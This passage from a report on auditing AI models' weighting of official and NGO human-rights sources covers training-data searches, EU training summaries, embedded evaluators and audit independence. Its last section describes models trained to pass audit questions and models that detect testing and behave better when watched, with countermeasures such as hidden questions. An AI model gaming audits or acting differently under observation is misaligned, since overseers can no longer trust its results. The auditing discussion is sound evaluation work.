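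Auditors should ask each question in three ways to help find the cause of any gap between languages. If the gap appears with search turned off, it probably comes from training. If it appears when the model reads the same fixed set of documents, the model is using them differently depending on the language of the question. A gap that appears only with live search suggests that the search software is finding different sources.

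A model passes if the raters choose the Spanish answer about half the time and it refuses about equally often in each language. But this test measures consistency, not accuracy, so a model that repeated the department's denial in every language would also pass.

### Searching the training data

The other four tests examine the model's answers. In this one, auditors search the training data to check whether the developer prepared the text as promised, for example by counting each passage once and keeping the original author's name.

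The auditor picks distinctive passages from the State Department, Amnesty and Human Rights Watch and searches the data for copies, as Waight's team did. The auditor then counts the copies of each passage and how many of them name the author. If the developer promised to count each passage once, its copies should together carry about the weight of a single document, whoever published it. If the developer promised labels, nearly all the copies should have one. The search will miss paraphrases, and it can't show how the text affected the model's answers.

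An auditor can search the training data only if it has been released, and most developers don't release theirs. Open datasets include CulturaX and the collections used to train OLMo, one of the model families that Schuster's team tested. With OLMo, an auditor could run all five tests on the same model and check whether the claims with the most unattributed copies are the ones it repeats as fact. For a closed model, an auditor can only check whether it completes phrases from the reports, which doesn't show how much of their text was in the training data.

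### What the EU's training summaries reveal

Outsiders can learn a little more from the summary of training content that European law requires developers to publish when they place a general-purpose model on the EU market. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must include. For pages that a developer collected itself, it must list the top 10% of web domains, ranked by how much content came from each. Smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

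Such a list could tell an auditor whether state.gov and amnesty.org were among the larger sources, but it has several gaps:

- It stops at the level of "example.com". An entry for state.gov would cover visa forms and travel warnings as well as human rights reports, and one for gov.uk would cover most of the British government.
- It leaves out pages that reached the developer through someone else's collection, such as Common Crawl. The developer only has to name the collection, if it is a large one.
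- Developers don't have to disclose how much of each source they used. They give the total amount of text as one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).
- Documents that a model retrieves to answer a question don't count as training content unless the model learns from them.

The ranking rule also doesn't make clear whether developers should rank domains separately for text, images and video or all together, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*. In a combined ranking, large video sites could push a text site like Amnesty's off the list.

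The lists have hardly mattered so far because developers haven't supplied them. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 summaries by the time enforcement began in August 2026. According to the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), none listed the specific websites the developer crawled, and most developers who used Common Crawl didn't give the version. By early December the lab had found 80 summaries and believed that 46 more models should have one.

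The grades below come from the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. The lab grades each public summary of training content from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method, which scores up to 242 items in a document.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
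|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

These grades assess documentation, so the lab can see that a summary is vague, but without the data it can't tell whether a clear one is true. The Commission's AI Office can demand corrections and impose fines, but it won't check whether a developer used a specific work. An NGO may learn more by asking the developer directly. The Commission recommends that developers tell anyone with a legitimate interest whether they scraped a particular domain, so Amnesty could ask about its own site, though the developer doesn't have to answer.

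Even a complete list of training pages wouldn't explain why some were included and others weren't. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) points out that developers don't reveal how their crawlers choose pages. He cites research suggesting that these choices can over-represent older, well-linked institutional sites in English. The State Department's site fits that description well.

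The developer may not know some of the rules. Business Insider's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI* (2025) described a spreadsheet of sites that contract workers could and could not use. More than 120 sites were permitted, including Bloomberg and Harvard University, and others were barred, including the *New York Times* and Reddit. Anthropic responded that a contractor, Surge AI, had made the list without Anthropic's knowledge. The list worked as a source-weighting policy, but an auditor who read only Anthropic's published documents would not have found it.

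### What evaluators can see inside the companies

An evaluator working inside a company could in principle read the instructions hidden from users, the rules for ranking search results and the reference answers that graders use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model miss problems that arise earlier in development. Inside access would help an auditor find out whether a lean came from pretraining, grading or search, while the five tests can mostly show only that the lean exists.

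Some AI companies have begun giving outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members work with company equipment and internal tools. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

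These evaluators mostly look for other dangers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception, manipulation and gaming a score. Its examples don't include how the models treat official sources, though such a review could easily cover that.

Evaluators also can't publish everything they see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. A company could make the same argument about its search rankings or its mix of training data. But METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on it. A source-weighting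 auditor should insist on at least the same right, so that readers can tell which findings are supported by published evidence and which they have to take on trust.

### Who should do the auditing?

Nearly everyone with the means to run these tests has a stake in the result. The US government publishes the reports in question and also buys the models. The European Commission has had the power to evaluate models itself since August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but it also publishes official documents. Amnesty can't impartially grade a test in which its own account is one of the two answers. Developers have the best access to the models, but they also have the strongest reason to want them to pass.

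Anthropic's standard for evaluators is that they shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. The standard doesn't cover politics, so an evaluator who meets it may still have firm views about the Trump administration that could affect which passages go into the test.

An audit's result can also depend on the method used. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, measured the politics of language models in four ways. For models that had only been pretrained, political questionnaires gave results near the centre, while the other three methods found a mild lean to the left. Rozado accepts that any method can be criticised for its own bias, and he calls for independent platforms to monitor models.

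A joint audit by people who expect opposite results might work. A team that shares Marco Rubio's view of the older reports and a team that thinks the reports on 2024 were a whitewash could each choose half of the passages. The teams would agree in advance on the list of allies and the pass marks, and a university group would run the tests and publish every answer. This would be slow, and the teams might never agree on who counts as an ally. In that case, they could publish results for both lists to show readers how much the verdict depends on the choice of list.

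### Training to the test

A developer who knows the audit questions can train a model to answer them. A model trained on enough questions about El Salvador might learn to doubt the State Department on that country but still trust other self-serving official denials.

Auditors usually keep some questions secret. If a model passes 95% of the published questions but only 65% of equally hard hidden ones, it has probably learned the answers and not the policy. This can happen by accident, because articles about the audit may end up in the next model's training data. New editions of the reports supply fresh questions every year, and the auditor can also change the governments involved or use invented ministries. A model that has learned the policy should handle these questions as well as it handles those about El Salvador.

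Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, which Apollo Research lists among the limits of outside evaluation, and they may behave better when they do. An auditor can make the tests harder to detect by placing the questions inside ordinary requests, such as help with a school essay on Central America. Auditors should also use ordinary paid accounts, so that the company can't give them a better-behaved version, and repeat the tests after each update.

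Training a model on tasks that resemble the audit can be legitimate. For instance, training it on the same passage attributed to authors with and without a stake in the subject is close to the label-swap test. The training has worked if the model then passes hidden questions about governments that the training didn't cover.
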